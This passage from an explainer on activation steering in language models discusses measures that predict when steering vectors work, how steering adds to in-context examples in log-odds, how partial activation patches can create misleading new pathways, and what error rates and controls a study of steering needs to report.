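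In the invented example used earlier to explain Bortoletto and colleagues' method, the differences between right and wrong completions were (2.0, 0.6) when Noor missed the swap and (−2.0, 0.4) when she saw it. Their average, the steering vector, was (0, 0.5). The cosine similarities between each difference and the steering vector are 0.29 and 0.20. The agreement is the mean of these, only about 0.24, because the two differences point in nearly opposite directions.

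The other measure, the discriminability index *d*′, shows how well the vector's direction separates the two kinds of activation:

*d*′ = distance between the two averages ÷ typical spread of each group

If the averages are 1 and −1 and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, *d*′ is 4, and a cut-off halfway between the averages classifies about 98% of activations correctly. With a standard deviation of 2, *d*′ is 1, and the same cut-off classifies only about 69% correctly.

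Across the 36 behaviours, higher values of both measures were associated with larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. More examples of the same kind probably wouldn't help much, because for most behaviours a vector built from 150 examples was almost the same as one built from 500.

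These measures take little compute and can be calculated before steering, but they can't show whether a vector represents the right thing. A vector built only from false-belief stories could have high agreement and still push the model towards the wrong answer, "oat milk", when Noor saw the swap. The correlations also come from one model and only multiple-choice questions.

Braun also trained classifiers to find better directions than the steering vector. The classifiers separated the two groups with little overlap, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. But each classifier had only 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers, and a flat boundary can almost always separate so few points in so many dimensions, whatever their labels. Showing that a probe can detect behaviours that steering can't control would require testing the classifiers on new activations.

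### Combining steering with a prompt

Examples in a prompt can change a model's behaviour in much the same way as steering. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave models up to 128 sample exchanges in which the assistant answered like a particular kind of person, such as a narcissist. They then asked a new yes-or-no question while adding a steering vector for the same personality. A simple equation predicted the answers:

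log-odds of answering in character = *b* + *am* + *γN*<sup>1−α</sup>

- *b* is the model's initial inclination to answer in character, which is negative if it normally wouldn't.
- *m* is the strength of the steering vector, and *a* is its effect per unit of strength.
- *N* is the number of examples in the prompt, and *γ* sets how much they count.
- α makes each further example count for less than the one before.

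Bigelow and colleagues interpret this in terms of Bayes' rule. Steering changes how likely the model considers the personality before it reads any examples, and the examples then act as evidence. The two effects add up in log-odds, and the model becomes more likely than not to answer in character once the sum passes zero. That happens when the number of examples reaches

*N*\* = [−(*b* + *am*) ÷ *γ*]<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

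With the invented values *b* = −4, *a* = 2, *γ* = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the probability of answering in character would be as follows.

| Steering strength | No examples | 16 examples | 64 examples | Threshold *N*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 64 |
| 1 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 16 |
| 2 | 50% | 88% | 98% | 0 |

Steering at strength 1 raises the probability by 10 percentage points when the prompt has no examples and by 38 points when it has 16. The vector is the same in both cases, but with 16 examples the model is closer to the threshold. A small change in steering strength can therefore make a large difference to behaviour near the threshold and hardly any far from it.

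For Llama-3.1-8B, the equation's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities at steering strengths not used to fit it. It worked about as well for the 70-billion-parameter version. When steering was too strong, the pattern no longer held and the answers drifted towards chance. In some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation to averages over many questions, and an average can be highly predictable even if the individual answers vary a lot. The equation can therefore fit those averages even though it gives every question the same shift in log-odds, while steering has been found to move about a third of answers the wrong way.

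If steering and prompting add up in this way, comparing a steered model only with the same model given a plain prompt shows little about the value of steering. A fairer comparison is with the unsteered model given a good prompt. In the invented example, 16 examples without steering have exactly the same effect as steering at strength 1 without examples. This is an inference from Bigelow and colleagues' equation, as they didn't compare steering with prompting directly. For Noor's story, the unsteered model would be prompted to consider what each character saw. Such a prompt greatly improved GPT-4o's predictions of behaviour in SimpleToM.

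A prompt can also lead the model to process each story differently, whereas a fixed vector adds the same numbers to the model's activations for every story. The equation leaves out this advantage of prompting. Steering still has practical uses, since it doesn't lengthen the prompt and a user can't simply argue against it, but these uses don't make it better evidence of a hidden ability.

### Interventions that create a new route to the answer

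Even when an intervention works reliably, it may not act on the mechanism the model normally uses. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in 2023 how this can happen when researchers patch only a small part of an activation.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if Noor missed the swap and −1 if she saw it, but the later layers don't use it. The second is 0 in both versions of the story, but the later layers would make the model answer "oat milk" if it rose above 0.5. The activation is therefore (1, 0) when she missed the swap and (−1, 0) when she saw it, and the model gives the same answer both times.

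Now the researchers patch only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1). That part is (0.5, 0.5) when she missed the swap and (−0.5, −0.5) when she saw it. Replacing (−0.5, −0.5) with (0.5, 0.5) changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model answers "oat milk". The patch has carried information from the first number, which the model ignores, into the second, which normally never changes. The result could be mistaken for evidence that the researchers have found where the model stores Noor's belief and uses it to answer.

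Copying the whole activation would expose the mistake, because it would give (1, 0) and leave the answer unchanged. Prakash and colleagues' patches passed this check.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of a misleading patch was too broad, since even sound explanations could meet it. They attributed the examples in real models to the way Makelov's team had trained and tested its patches. Their objections concern how to recognise misleading patches and how much the examples prove, so a patch could still work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

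Steering raises the same concern when it produces unusual activations. The triage experiment also shows that a corrected answer alone is weak evidence about what a vector represents. At strength 1, a random vector corrected seven missed hazards, while the vector built for the purpose corrected five.

### What to measure before relying on steering

Anyone using steering in practice would need to count both the errors it fixes and the errors it causes on every kind of case the model will be used on, and to know how common each kind is. Only 6% of the real patient messages in the triage experiment contained a hazard. Among 1,000 such messages, raising the detection rate by 10 percentage points would catch six more hazards, while raising the false-alarm rate by the same amount would add 94 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed hazard does and how much time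 doctors have to check the alarms.

A study also needs the same counts for a good prompt, a random vector of equal strength and, if the answers involve randomness, a second run with no intervention. The test has to be large enough to estimate the rate of spoiled answers precisely. Steering at strength 10 spoiled four of Qwen's 65 correct detections, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 15%.

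Steering may also harm a model's other abilities. Braun reports that when Rimsky and colleagues steered Llama-2 at ordinary strengths, its score on the MMLU exam fell by only a couple of percentage points. Stronger steering noticeably worsened its writing. A multiple-choice test can miss that damage because the model only has to produce a letter.

Finally, the vector has to work on inputs unlike those used to build it. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that had worked well before usually still worked, but less well on average, and they failed for several behaviours. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added instructions. This is inconvenient because people mostly want to steer models towards behaviour they don't already show.

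A steering vector for triage built from one doctor's invented messages would need a separate test on messages from real patients. Basu and colleagues had 200 real messages, but only 12 contained a hazard, and Qwen had missed nine of those 12. These are too few cases to tell whether steering would help.
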